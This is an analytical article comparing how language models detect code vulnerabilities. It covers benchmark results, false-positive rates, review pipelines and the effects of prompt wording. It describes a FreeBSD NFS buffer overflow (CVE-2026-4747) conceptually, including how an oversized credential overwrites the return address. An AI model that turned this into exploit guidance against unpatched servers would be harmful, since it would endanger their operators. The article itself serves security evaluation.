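The clearest support is that GPT-OSS-20b passed and the larger GPT-OSS-120b failed. But in most comparisons within a model family, the larger model did better or the models tied. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right three times out of three, while the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash was never right. OpenAI's o3 was right three times out of three, while o4-mini was right once. Claude Opus 4.5 got a borderline pass, while Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 failed. All three sizes of GPT-4.1 failed.

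Not all of the open models that passed are small. DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion parameters, although it uses only 37 billion of them at a time. Gemma 4 31B and Codestral, which are much smaller, both failed. The results show only that a high price didn't guarantee a correct answer.

Most of the models that passed, including o3, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are designed to work through a problem in writing before they answer. This seems a more likely reason for their success than size, since the test requires keeping track of a list over five steps. It isn't a complete explanation, because GPT-OSS-120b is designed the same way and failed.

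Some of the differences between models may be due to chance. The appendix shows only one run for 22 of the 33 models, including both GPT-OSS models, and Qwen3 32B and o4-mini each passed on some runs and failed on others. If two models each pass half the time, and each is run once, there is a one in four chance that the smaller model will pass and the larger one will fail.

Iranmanesh and colleagues gave ten models, including the two GPT-OSS models, 1,974 cases from the OWASP Benchmark that CodeQL had flagged and asked which alerts were false. In their F1 score, correctly dismissing a false alarm counts as a true positive. With a plain prompt, GPT-OSS-120b scored 0.825 and GPT-OSS-20b 0.690. With a longer prompt that included the data's path through the code and advice about the type of flaw, they scored 0.897 and 0.884. The larger model did better with both prompts, whereas the smaller one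 did better in AISLE's test on one servlet.

Fort also claims, more modestly, that model rankings change from one security task to the next, and the evidence for this is stronger. On 58 alerts from seven real Java projects, Iranmanesh and colleagues found GPT-OSS-20b ahead with the longer prompt, by 0.904 to 0.853, and behind with the plain prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.910 on the OWASP cases and 0.372 on the real projects. On AISLE's own test with a repaired FreeBSD function, GPT-OSS-120b was right every time and GPT-OSS-20b was never right.

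### Passing without tracing the list

A model could also pass Fort's test without understanding the servlet. AISLE showed the models only the safe version, so a model that calls all code safe would get full marks. Qwen3 32B, which passed three times out of four, also called an OpenBSD function secure although it contained a 27-year-old flaw. Showing each model a second servlet that reads item 0 would have settled this with little extra work.

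Fort thinks the snippet is almost certainly in the training data of large models, and OWASP publishes a spreadsheet with the correct answer for every servlet. Xiong and Zhang looked for signs of memorisation by giving three models only the name of each test case. The models guessed between 49.8% and 51.6% of the answers correctly, no better than chance. They had evidently not memorised which test numbers were vulnerable, but they might still recognise the code when shown it.

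The code also contains hints. The harmless values are called "safe" and "moresafe", and in the servlet that Iranmanesh and colleagues print, a programmer's comment next to the last step describes it as getting the last "safe" value. A model that relied on these words would reach the right verdict without tracing the list's contents. Memorisation and hints would normally help a model, so they are more reason to doubt the passes than the failures.

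Xiong and Zhang also ran a much larger test that did include vulnerable code. They asked models to review the alerts of the four conventional tools, which together had flagged 98.3% of the safe servlets. Given a single prompt, Claude Sonnet 4, which failed AISLE's test, wrongly upheld the alerts on 23.0% of the safe servlets, GPT-5 on 20.4% and DeepSeek Chat on 11.2%. One wrong answer about one servlet is therefore weak evidence of how often a model will be wrong on the rest of the suite.

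When Claude Sonnet 4 ran inside SWE-agent, software that lets a model open other files and run commands, it wrongly upheld only 6.3%. But it also dismissed 314 of the 1,411 real flaws it reviewed, or 22%. It dismissed only 1.1% of the real SQL injections but 84.5% of the real cases of weak hashing, where a program scrambles data with an outdated method. The low false-alarm rate therefore reflects real skill on SQL injection, but on weak hashing the model was dismissing nearly everything.

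*QASecClaw* (2026) reports a better tradeoff on the full suite. Adding a language model to review a conventional tool's alerts cut false positives from 560 to 64 and lowered the detection rate by only 3.1%.

### Warning about fragile code

An auditor that traces the code correctly still has to decide what to tell the developer. The servlet still builds its query by pasting text together, and a programmer who later tidies up the odd-looking list could easily let the visitor's input through. Fort's model answer is that the code is safe today but fragile. OpenAI's o3 put it as "Safe by accident; one refactor and you are vulnerable". A refactor is a reorganisation of code meant to leave its behaviour unchanged.

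OWASP ruled on this long before AISLE's test, because some makers of conventional tools wanted credit for pointing out such weaknesses. It decided that a warning about code like this is a false positive unless the tool marks it as something an attacker cannot currently exploit. This rule seems right for language models too. o3's answer is correct under it, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's is wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described the code accurately but mislabeled the warning, which would still waste a reviewer's time.

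Code marked "safe" in these suites can still have other flaws. OWASP's answer key covers only one type of flaw per servlet. Xiong and Zhang examined 85 runs in which a model working as an agent wrongly upheld an alert about weak encryption. In all 85, the model had objected to something else, usually that the servlet sends technical details of an error to the visitor's browser. The servlets do send these details, which can reveal sensitive information about the application. The reports count as false alarms under the answer key because they don't concern encryption.

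## The repaired FreeBSD function, with and without a review stage

AISLE's servlet test used only safe code. In its test on FreeBSD, an open-source operating system, the models at first saw only a vulnerable function. Someone outside AISLE then gave one of those models the repaired function, and it reported a flaw there too.

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it released only to selected partners. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) described several flaws that the model had found without human help, including CVE-2026-4747, a 17-year-old flaw that could let an attacker on the internet take full control of a FreeBSD file server. FreeBSD (2026) had announced the fix on 26 March and credited "Nicholas Carlini using Claude".

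AISLE responded within two days. It had given the vulnerable function to eight cheaper models, and all eight found the flaw, including GPT-OSS-20b, which uses only 3.6 billion of its parameters at a time. Fort argued that finding flaws like this one doesn't require a restricted model, as long as something else has already picked out the right code.

### An unchecked length

The flaw works like the one in the C program with the 64-byte block. FreeBSD can share files over a network through a system called NFS, whose server checks a signature on some requests. To do this, the function `svc_rpc_gss_validate` rebuilds the start of the request in a 128-byte block of memory. It writes eight four-byte header fields, which leaves 96 bytes, and then copies in the credential that the client sent.

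The client sets the credential's length. *ANT-2026-MVVACQKN*, Anthropic's report on the flaw, states that an earlier function rejects any credential above 400 bytes, but that no code compared the length with the 96 bytes left in the block. A 400-byte credential therefore overwrites the next 304 bytes of memory. These include the address where the processor continues when the function ends, so the attacker can choose what runs next. The copy happens before the signature check, so the attacker doesn't need an account. The attack works only if the server has loaded an optional module, `kgssapi.ko`.

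The fix by Johnston (2026), in *rpcsec_gss*, adds a comparison before the copy:

`if (oa->oa_length > sizeof(rpchdr) - 8 * BYTES_PER_XDR_UNIT)`

Here `oa_length` is the length of the credential, `sizeof(rpchdr)` is the size of the block, 128 bytes, and the last part is the 32 bytes of header fields. The function rejects the request if the credential is longer than 96 bytes. Anthropic had suggested enlarging the block to 432 bytes instead, so that the longest permitted credential would fit. The choice of repair affected the later test, because most of the false alarms concerned the comparison, which would not have been in the code if the block had been enlarged.

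An auditor has some reason to be suspicious of a repair like this. Kerberos, an authentication system from MIT, had a similar flaw in a function with almost the same name. The first fix did not account for the header fields and left a 32-byte overflow, which the developers corrected a day later (tlyu, 2007, *fix CVE-2007-3999 svc_auth_gss.c buffer overflow*). An auditor would have been right to report an overflow after that first fix, but the same report would be wrong here because Johnston's fix subtracts the header fields.

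### Six models on both versions

After AISLE published its results, Chase Brower pointed out on X that GPT-OSS-20b still reported a vulnerability when he gave it the repaired function. Fort called this "a very fair test" and on 9 April added results for six of the eight models, each run three times on both versions of the function.

| Model | Flaw found in vulnerable version | Repaired version cleared |
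|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Codestral | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Total | 18 of 18 | 6 of 18 |

The detection rate was 100% and the false-positive rate was 67%. Gemma 4 31B isn't in the table because it was tested on the repaired version only once. That test also produced a false alarm.

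GPT-OSS-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 flagged the function every time, whichever version they saw. Judged by their verdicts alone, they did no better than a program that always answers "vulnerable". But their explanations in the first test show that they had found something specific. Kimi K2 wrote that "No validation ensures oa->oa_length <= 96 before copying", which is the comparison Johnston later added to the code.

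The explanations weren't all accurate, though. Seven of the eight models calculated that 96 bytes were left in the block, while DeepSeek R1 gave 88. Fort calls its answer "arguably the most precise" for counting the credential's type and length as part of the header. But those two fields are already among the eight header fields, for which the fix subtracts 32 bytes in total, so 96 is correct.

All 18 runs on repaired code tested the same function, so they can't establish how often any of these models raises false alarms in general. The ranking is also uncertain, because a model that cleared the repaired function half the time would have a one in eight chance of clearing it in all three runs. If all six models were like that, there would be about a 55% chance of at least one perfect score. GPT-OSS-120b repeated its perfect score in AISLE's next test, so luck is a less likely explanation for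 its result.

### Why a negative length does not get past the check

The models' most common objection was that `oa_length` could be negative. A length of −1 is below 96, so it would pass the comparison, and the copying routine would treat it as a very large positive number. Real C programs contain this mistake, so the objection sounds plausible.

FreeBSD, however, declares the field as `u_int`, an unsigned integer, which can't hold a negative value. The check would work even if the field were signed, because `sizeof` gives an unsigned number and C converts an ordinary signed integer to unsigned before comparing the two. A length of −1 would become the largest number the unsigned type can hold, more than 4 billion even on a 32-bit system, so the function would reject the request. The earlier function that reads the credential also treats the length as unsigned and rejects anything above 400.

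If AISLE's prompt for the repaired version opened the same way as its prompt for the vulnerable one, the models had no way to look up the field's type. The function doesn't give the type, because it refers to a structure whose fields FreeBSD declares in another file. AISLE published its prompts, and a user called BoiledCabbage quoted the opening of the one for the vulnerable version on Hacker News. It includes the facts that the length comes from the network packet and that a limit of 400 is defined elsewhere, but not the type. The fix may even have misled the models, since its new log message prints the length with `%d`, C's format for signed numbers.

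A model could therefore reasonably have asked whether the length was signed. But a negative length could not defeat the check, because the comparison with `sizeof` rules that out whether the length is signed or unsigned. The objection that it could is a hallucination in the broad sense, though it also shows that these models had noticed the new check.

The same error can go unnoticed inside a correct detection. In *System Over Model, Tested*, the security blogger clearbluejar quotes Gemma 4 31B on the vulnerable version. Gemma correctly reports the overflow but adds that the length can be "arbitrarily large or negative", when it can be neither. A tester who used only vulnerable code and checked only the verdict would have marked this answer correct.

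### Adding a sceptical reviewer

Fort took the false alarms as evidence that a model needs a system around it to catch its mistakes. About a week later, Fort's *System Over Model* presented such a system, a free scanner called nano-analyzer. It is about 1,700 lines of Python and sends every source file through three stages.

First, a model writes a security briefing on the file, covering what the code does, where outside data enters and which blocks of memory have a fixed size. Then the model gets the code, the briefing and a few worked examples, and looks for flaws. AISLE wrote the examples and instructions mainly for memory errors in C and C++, such as the FreeBSD flaw.

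The third stage is the review. According to the tool's documentation, AISLE's *Nano-analyzer*, every finding of at least medium severity goes to a sceptical reviewer, which is another request to the model. The reviewer can search the whole project for text, for example to check whether another function already limits a length. There are five rounds by default. Each reviewer sees the earlier arguments and is told to look for new evidence. A final request, the arbiter, then accepts or rejects the finding. The same small model does all of these jobs unless the user changes the settings, and it never runs the code.

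A reviewer can use the text search to look up how FreeBSD declares `oa_length` and so correct the signed-length error. Fort doesn't report whether any reviewer did this.

He tested six models on the whole 1,653-line file that contains the function, with three runs on each version. Three of the models were also in the earlier test.

| Model | Function alone: flaw found | Function alone: repair cleared | Nano-analyzer: flaw found | Nano-analyzer: silent on repair |
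|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Total | 9 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 8 of 9 |

The other three models came from OpenAI. GPT-5.4 was right in all six runs. GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano each missed the flaw once and never reported a flaw in the repaired version.

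For the three shared models, false alarms on the repair fell from four to one, but missed flaws rose from none to three. The models gave 14 correct answers out of 18 in both tests, and the net score was 56 in both. On these figures, the models had become less likely to report this flaw but no better at telling the two versions apart. Although the total did not change, GPT-OSS-20b improved a great deal and Qwen3 32B got worse. Qwen3 32B reported the flaw in one run out of three on each version, so the two runs in which it did not report the flaw in the repaired file are no evidence that it recognised the repair.

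The two tests differ too much to measure the effect of the review stage fairly. Finding one flaw in 1,653 lines is harder than finding it in a short function, so the review stage might have helped even though the total did not change. The scoring on repaired code was also more lenient the second time. In the first test, calling the repaired function vulnerable counted as a false alarm. In the second, Fort counted only findings related to CVE-2026-4747, so a run could report nonexistent flaws elsewhere in the file and still count as silent. He gives no results for the same file without the review, which would have shown how many false alarms the reviewers removed and how many real findings they rejected.

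Making an auditor less likely to report anything can still be useful on a real project, where safe functions vastly outnumber vulnerable ones. Whether nano-analyzer reports few enough problems depends on all of its reports, including the ones this test ignored.

AISLE also tested the scanner on flaws it had previously found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The scanner reliably detected only a handful of them, and no model detected some of the others. Fort published per-model results for the flaw detected most reliably. GPT-5.4 found it three times out of three, and GPT-5.4-nano found it once. He reports no runs on the repaired version of that code.

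### Is it the system or the model?

Fort sums up his position as "the moat is the system, not the model", where a moat is a lasting advantage over competitors. He points out that Anthropic also used a system. As Carlini and colleagues describe it, Mythos Preview first ranked FreeBSD's files by how likely they were to contain interesting bugs. Separate copies of the model then examined different files, running the software to check for suspected bugs. Finally, another copy reviewed the reports.

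Running the software is a much stronger safeguard against false alarms than more rounds of argument. A tool called AddressSanitizer detects when a running program accesses memory it shouldn't, so a report that includes such a crash describes a real error. Carlini and colleagues say that all 112 bugs that the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 reported to Firefox using this method were genuine. The negative-length objection would have failed at this step, since no request could have made the repaired function overflow. The method doesn't work for every kind of flaw, because some flaws, such as a login function that admits the wrong person, don't cause a crash.

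AISLE's own results give less support to the second half of Fort's slogan. Inside nano-analyzer, GPT-OSS-120b made no mistakes in six runs and Qwen3 32B made three. The system was the same, so the choice of model evidently mattered, unless the difference was luck. Cloudflare's account of using Mythos Preview in its own system also suggests that the model matters. Cloudflare tunes that system to report too much rather than too little, but says that Mythos Preview's findings were clearer and took less work to accept or dismiss.

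AISLE's commercial interest matters here too, since it sells such a system. When promoting its own FreeBSD findings, AISLE told readers that Mythos Preview had "missed quite a bit". Semgrep, which published one of the main rebuttals of AISLE's claims, also has a commercial interest because it sells code-scanning products.

Critics mainly complained that AISLE had done the hard part for the models. On Hacker News, johnfn compared the test to pointing at one acre of land and asking whether it held gold, when Mythos Preview had searched a continent. BoiledCabbage added that the prompt contained only 27 lines of a function about 60 lines long. In the LessWrong discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, a commenter described the task as "distinguishing a needle from a single straw" and thought 12 false alarms in 18 runs suggested terrible specificity.

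Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested five models on the same flaw, eight times each, with a plain request to find the vulnerability. Given the whole file, GPT-5.4 reported the right function as its main finding in two runs. Claude Opus 4.6 reported it in seven, but always after a different bug. Gemini 3.1 Pro never did. Given only the function, all three models flagged it in all eight runs.

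Semgrep nevertheless states in its summary that no model found the flaws "without extremely revealing hints". Its own results for the FreeBSD flaw contradict this, unless isolating the function counts as such a hint. Semgrep also overstates AISLE's help by saying that the models received a precise description of how the flaw worked. The quoted opening gives the source of the length and the limit of 400, but doesn't mention that a check is missing. The limit probably helped the models calculate the size of the overflow more than it helped them find the flaw. In Semgrep's runs without the limit, no model earned the top grade, which required stating either the 400-byte limit or the 304-byte overflow.

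Some of those function-level successes are weak evidence, though. Semgrep graded Gemini's runs as naming the right function but not the mechanism it was looking for, and when a prompt contains only one function, any reported bug will be in the right one. The results for DeepSeek R1 are unclear because the text reports no successes but the run-by-run table lists four. Semgrep didn't test repaired code, so the models might have flagged the fixed function just as often.

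A model can also isolate a function without knowing in advance that it is vulnerable. *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, by Vidoc Security, another vendor, describes a test in which the model divided the file into pieces and separate copies examined one piece each. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each found the FreeBSD flaw in three out of three runs. The vulnerable function was piece 30 of 42. Vidoc doesn't say how many flaws the models reported in the other 41 pieces.

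That number would do much to settle the argument. A program can easily show a model every function in a project, so AISLE's isolated test is more relevant than its critics allow. But the model will then see thousands of safe functions, and if it responds to them as most of AISLE's models did to the repaired one, its output will be unusable. On Hacker News, johnfn guessed that a small model given 10,000 files would report 9,500 vulnerabilities, or none, and admitted that this was conjecture.

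### About fifty files

clearbluejar, who teaches a course on this kind of workflow, put the question to a modest test by running nano-analyzer on the roughly 50 files around the vulnerable function. That is about 20,000 lines, far less than the full kernel that AISLE itself scanned. The models were Gemma 4 31B and GPT-OSS-20b, with three rounds of review rather than five.

Gemma's scan produced 157 candidate flaws, and the review accepted 30. After reading all 30 against the source code, clearbluejar found one real defect, an unrelated bug that can make the system lock up. CVE-2026-4747 wasn't on the list. Gemma's scan output had described a strict check that limited the copy to 96 bytes, but this version of the code had no such check. This invented check caused a missed flaw instead of a false alarm. The review stage couldn't correct the mistake because it receives only what the scan passes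 on.

GPT-OSS-20b produced 173 candidates. The review accepted 21, and nearly all of those were again false. This time the real flaw reached the review. The review rated it valid in one round and uncertain in two, so the system dropped it.

Both misses were partly bad luck. When clearbluejar repeated the scan of the vulnerable file, Gemma found the flaw in all 17 runs, and GPT-OSS-20b's finding passed the review in 11 of 14 further attempts. A user who ran the scanner several times would probably have found the flaw, but would have had to pick it out from dozens of false reports. Fort's test on the single file couldn't reveal this problem because it ignored reports about anything other than the flaw.

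A separate check on the vulnerable and repaired versions also showed how much a single run can mislead. GPT-OSS-20b told the two apart without hints in this check, although it had failed all three of AISLE's first runs on the repaired function. Gemma 4 31B flagged the repaired version once, then cleared it in all six repeats.

To reduce the noise, clearbluejar added a review stage using the same models. Its prompt instructs the model to trace each accepted finding back to a point where an attacker could enter, and to reject the finding if the attacker can't reach the code or if another check already limits the data. This cut Gemma's list from 30 findings to 5 and GPT-OSS-20b's from 21 to 4. When clearbluejar fed in the real flaw separately, the review stage kept it all five times.

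These figures support AISLE's claim that a better system can remove many false alarms without a better model. They don't show that the remaining reports are worth reading. Gemma's original 30 findings didn't include CVE-2026-4747, so the 5 left after filtering didn't either. clearbluejar described those 5 as cases where an attacker could reach the code but something already limited the data. The lock-up bug doesn't fit that description, so the filter apparently removed the only real defect on the list.

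## Claude Opus 4.6 on 435 pairs, and how the request changes the count

AISLE's tests on repaired code all used one function. On 2 April 2026, a few days before AISLE's first test, the company ZeroPath published an experiment that tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on PrimeVul's 435 test pairs. Each pair is a single C function before and after a security fix. *Benchmarking Opus 4.6 For Vuln Detection* (Walker, 2026) describes the experiment.

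ZeroPath sells an AI code scanner, which it advertises as cutting noise by 90%. Walker concludes that Opus needs a larger system around it to be practical for big companies. That conclusion serves ZeroPath's commercial interests, and the experiment didn't test it, because it included no such system. The measurements are easier to trust, since ZeroPath published its code and data.

### A list of flaws in place of a yes or no

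Ding and colleagues had asked for a yes or no about each function. Walker wanted to know which flaws each answer was based on, because a fixed function can contain a second, real flaw, and a model can flag a vulnerable function for the wrong reason.

ZeroPath therefore asked Opus to list every flaw it found in a function, and accepted an empty list. Another language model then compared the two lists for each pair and linked the findings that described the same problem. Finally, Opus read about the CVE, studied the fix and decided which findings described that flaw. This last step is much easier than finding the flaw, because the patch shows where it was.

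ZeroPath checked samples of both steps by hand. All 50 links it examined were correct, and Opus agreed with a security researcher on 51 of 52 judgements about the CVE (98.1%). With samples this small, the true rates could be as low as about 93% for the links and 90% for the judgements. The study's most important gap for counting false alarms is that Walker reports no hand check of whether the findings unrelated to the CVE were real flaws.

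The lists allowed ZeroPath to use four measures, each a share of the 435 pairs:

- **P-C Compatible:** Opus listed at least one flaw in the vulnerable function and none in the fixed one. This is the nearest equivalent of pair-correct.
- **P-C Rigorous:** the same, but every flaw listed for the vulnerable function must also relate to the CVE.
- **CVE recall:** at least one finding described the CVE's flaw and appeared only on the vulnerable side.
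- **Fixed-only findings:** Opus listed at least one flaw in the fixed function that it had not listed for the vulnerable one.

CVE recall is stricter than its name suggests. If Opus reported the missing length check in the C program that copies a visitor's name into a 64-byte block, but then reported the same problem in the repaired program, the pair would not count.

### Findings that appear only after the fix

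Flaws reported only in the fixed function are the most telling sign that the model is inventing them. The two functions in a pair share nearly all their code, so any flaw the fix left alone is in both. A finding only in the fixed function should therefore mean that the fix created a flaw, which happens, but not often. When Opus did not have to give reasons, it produced such findings in 27.4% of pairs, or about 119 of the 435, and Walker rightly finds it implausible that one security fix in four adds a vulnerability.

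Another explanation, which Walker doesn't discuss, is that Opus doesn't always report the same things when it reads the same code. It could miss a real flaw in the vulnerable function and then notice it in the fixed one, which would make an old flaw look new. The findings that appeared only on the vulnerable side and were unrelated to the CVE would indicate how often this happens, because most of them would come from the same kind of inconsistency, but Walker's article doesn't give their number. The 27.4% is therefore an upper limit on newly invented flaws in fixed code, and probably not a very tight one.

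On many other fixed functions, Opus reported only findings that it had also reported on the vulnerable version. These functions make up 25% of the fixed functions, which is the share with any finding (52.4%) minus the fixed-only share. Some of these findings may be real flaws that the developers did not address, and others may claim that the repaired flaw is still there. The article doesn't separate the two, although ZeroPath's method could have done so.

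### What a demand for reasons did

ZeroPath tried four prompts. The first asked for a bare list of flaws, the second for limited evidence for each flaw, and the third for a long, structured justification. The fourth asked for the long justification and also made Opus submit its findings to a judge, another instance of a language model, and then revise or drop them. ZeroPath ran each prompt three times on all the pairs. The table gives the median of the three runs, in percent. The last two rows are calculated from the others, not reported by ZeroPath, and are approximate because the medians may come from different runs.

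| | No justification | Limited | Extensive | Extensive, plus verification agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE recall | 27.1 | 25.1 | 27.6 | 28.5 |
| P-C Compatible | 13.6 | 19.3 | 20.1 | 23.2 |
| P-C Rigorous | 8.7 | 14.5 | 15.4 | 16.1 |
| Vulnerable functions with a finding | 63.4 | 52.2 | 54.6 | 57.2 |
| Fixed functions with a finding | 52.4 | 36.6 | 37.7 | 43.2 |
| Fixed-only findings | 27.4 | 15.6 | 18.6 | 24.7 |
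| Net score | 11.0 | 15.6 | 16.9 | 14.0 |
| Reversed pairs | 2.6 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 9.2 |

Asking for limited evidence removed findings from about 69 fixed functions and lost about 9 detections of the CVE's flaw, which is a very good trade. A yes-or-no test would have made it look much worse. The share of vulnerable functions with a finding also fell, by 11 points, so most of the improvement would have seemed to come from Opus reporting less. The lists of findings show that most of those that disappeared were about something other than the CVE's flaw. Some may have been real flaws that nobody has recorded, but it's hard to believe that many were.

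The longer justification added little over the limited one. It raised CVE recall by 2.5 points and the pair score by less than one point, and the model reported findings in slightly more fixed functions. Walker credits the longer justification with "major precision improvements", which is true in comparison with no justification.

GPT-4 got 12.9% of pairs right in 2024, so Opus without justification looks hardly better than a model two years older. Opus has a higher net score, 11.0 against 4.6, because GPT-4 reversed far more pairs. Neither comparison is exact, because GPT-4 answered yes or no and saw a larger set of pairs. The best pair score for Opus is 23.2%. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* lists a similar figure, about 22%, as the highest for any model without special training. It also lists one result of 64% on these 435 pairs, from a system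 of several agents that first writes down what the code is supposed to do.

Walker also calls the results impressive compared with human review, because human reviewers had missed all of these flaws. But a flaw that reviewers catch before release never gets a CVE, so PrimeVul includes only flaws they missed and can't be used to compare Opus with them. Some of these functions may also have been in Opus's training data.

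### The verification agent

The verification agent produced the best pair score and the best CVE recall, and Walker treats it as the strongest of the four prompts, apart from its inconsistency. The gain in recall, about four pairs, is too small to be meaningful. Recall in every run with the agent fell within the range of the three runs without it, 27.1% to 29.7%.

The gain in the pair score is larger, but reversed pairs rose by about twice as much, from 3.2% to 9.2%. With the agent, Opus returned two empty lists for fewer pairs. Some of the pairs that changed became correct, but more became reversed, so the net score fell. The agent is supposed to catch false alarms, which should reduce findings on fixed functions, but these rose from 37.7% to 43.2%, and all of the increase came from fixed-only findings.

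Randomness alone can raise a pair score. A model that always gives the same answer on both sides of a pair gets no pairs right. If it changes some answers at random, it will get some pairs right and reverse about as many, even though it is no better at telling the two sides apart. The results with the verification agent partly fit this pattern, and they also varied the most from run to run.

Adding agents doesn't necessarily make an auditor more careful, and the results depend heavily on how the system combines their answers. Rajan (2026) built *MultiVer*, a detector with four agents that check security, correctness, performance and style, and used Claude Opus 4.5 for the difficult judgements. The system flags a function if either the security or the correctness agent flags it. On 100 vulnerable and 102 fixed Python samples, it flagged 82.7% of the vulnerable ones and 85.0% of the fixed ones.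 When Rajan weighted the agents' votes instead, the two rates fell to 37.7% and 35.3%.

Rajan presents the 82.7% as a record for a system without special training, and argues that a missed flaw does more harm than an unnecessary review. That may be true, but the system's F1 was 61.4%, lower than the 66% a program would get by flagging all 202 samples. On this test the agents determined how often the system flagged code but had almost no effect on which samples it flagged.

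### The same request, three times

ZeroPath's totals barely changed between runs. With the verification agent, the pair score was between 23.1% and 25.3% every time, although the pairs that counted toward it changed a lot.

| Prompt | Pair right in all three runs | Pair right in at least one | CVE flaw found in all three | CVE flaw found in at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No justification | 10.1% | 17.9% | 21.4% | 32.4% |
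| Limited | 15.2% | 24.1% | 21.1% | 29.2% |
| Extensive | 14.7% | 26.9% | 22.8% | 32.6% |
| Extensive, plus verification agent | 11.3% | 40.2% | 19.1% | 36.8% |

With limited justification, Opus got 105 pairs right at least once and 66 of them every time. With the verification agent, it got 175 right at least once but only 49 every time. Anyone who ran Opus with the verification agent, fixed what it reported and ran it again would get a noticeably different list.

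Other studies have found the same problem. In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026), no model gave consistent results over three attempts. This inconsistency may be useful if false alarms come and go while real findings keep returning, because a developer could then run the auditor several times and keep only what recurs.

Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* by running three Claude models at various settings on ten small JavaScript applications, with five runs of every combination. Their answer key was the output of Snyk Code, a conventional scanner that their employer sells. Of the 158 distinct findings that matched the key, 85% appeared in all five runs. Only 14% of the 161 unmatched findings did, and half appeared just once. Opus 4.6 was steadier than the other models, with at most six unmatched findings at either of its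 two settings. The applications were small and many of the flaws were familiar, so these results don't contradict ZeroPath's results on C code.

*The History Is the Detector* (2026) reports a similar pattern from ten runs of a scanner on one snapshot of Pillow, a Python library for images. Findings supported by several separate judgements within a run appeared in all ten runs 73.0% of the time, compared with 15.8% for findings supported by only one.

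Checking for recurrence can't remove a mistake that a model makes every time, though. One of the JavaScript applications pastes a visitor's name into an SQL query and passes it to a function called `dbQuery`, which only prints the text and returns an empty list. There is no database to inject into, yet the models reported SQL injection in all 25 runs. In another application, all 25 runs also reported SQL injection that was missing from the answer key, but Tal and colleagues think the models were right and their own scanner had missed a real flaw. Someone had to read the code to tell the two cases apart, because repeating the request gave the same result in both.

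### Who wrote it, and what a mistake would cost

ZeroPath changed what Opus had to produce. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (June 2026), Shahriar, Cai and colleagues instead changed a sentence or two in front of the code and left the task nearly the same. They ran eight models on the same 435 pairs, and each model had to answer yes or no with an explanation of at most ten words.

Each added sentence described the author of the code, described the task or the cost of a mistake, or gave the result of an earlier check. Each of these three kinds came in two wordings, each with a reassuring and an alarming version. The models also answered a neutral prompt. The table shows the share of fixed functions that the models flagged with the neutral prompt and with three of the additions. A few of the figures for Claude and Gemini come from the detection rate and precision or from the differences the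 study reports.

| Model | Neutral | "False alarms cause delays" | "A missed flaw can cause a breach" | An earlier analysis marked the code vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 91% | 57% | 87% | 90% |
| Llama 3.3 | 49% | 7% | 44% | 68% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 28% | 17% | 40% | 39% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 38% | 12% | 42% | 44% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 83% | 43% | 70% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% | 67% | 89% | 78% |
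| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63% | 49% | 67% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 67% | 87% | 86% |

(The phrases in quotation marks are shortened versions of the prompts.)

Mentioning the drawbacks of false alarms cut the false-positive rate on every model, by an average of 25 points, but it also cut the detection rate by an average of 25 points. ZeroPath's demand for evidence did better. Even when results are counted only as yes or no, it cut findings by 16 points on fixed functions and 11 points on vulnerable ones. The two results come from different models and different tasks, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

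Describing the code's author also changed the false-positive rate. Llama 3.3 flagged 80% of fixed functions when the prompt attributed them to a first-time contributor with a previously rejected contribution, up from 49% with the neutral prompt. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, Shahriar and colleagues found almost no difference between code attributed to a senior security engineer and code attributed to a new junior developer, but both descriptions raised its false-positive rate from 63% to nearly 80%. Their main measure doesn't reflect this rise because it compares the reassuring description with the alarming one.

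When asked to identify violations of secure coding guidelines instead of whether the code was safe or vulnerable, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached about 92%. I wouldn't call all of those reports false alarms, since code can break a guideline without being open to attack, and reporting that violation correctly answers the question.

Across all 48 combinations of model and wording, the false-positive rate changed by nearly the same amount as the detection rate, and the slope of the line through the points was 0.994. Shahriar and colleagues compare the added sentences to a volume knob because they make a model more or less likely to say "vulnerable" without helping it tell which code is vulnerable.

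They call this cognitive bias, but the evidence for that is weaker. A reviewer who hears that false alarms are expensive ought to raise fewer of them, and an earlier warning is a fair reason for suspicion. These models could also hardly tell the two sides of a pair apart with the neutral prompt, where their net scores ran from about −1 to 12. If a model's net score is near zero, anything that makes it flag more code must raise both rates by about the same amount, whether or not the reason is sensible. The slope of 0.994 mostly reflects this, so it doesn't show how the same sentences would affect a model that was good at recognising repairs.

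The explanations give stronger evidence that something had gone wrong. GPT-5.2 changed its verdict on nine vulnerable functions from safe to vulnerable when the prompt credited the code to the security engineer. It named the actual flaw in two cases, was partly right in two and was wrong in five. One of those five functions crashes if two attributes share a name, but GPT-5.2 reported that the code stored pointers to a loop variable and that these pointers might later refer to memory no longer in use. The code had no such problem. The verdict was still correct because the function was vulnerable, but the same hallucinated flaw would have produced a false alarm on a fixed function.

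### A false warning from another tool

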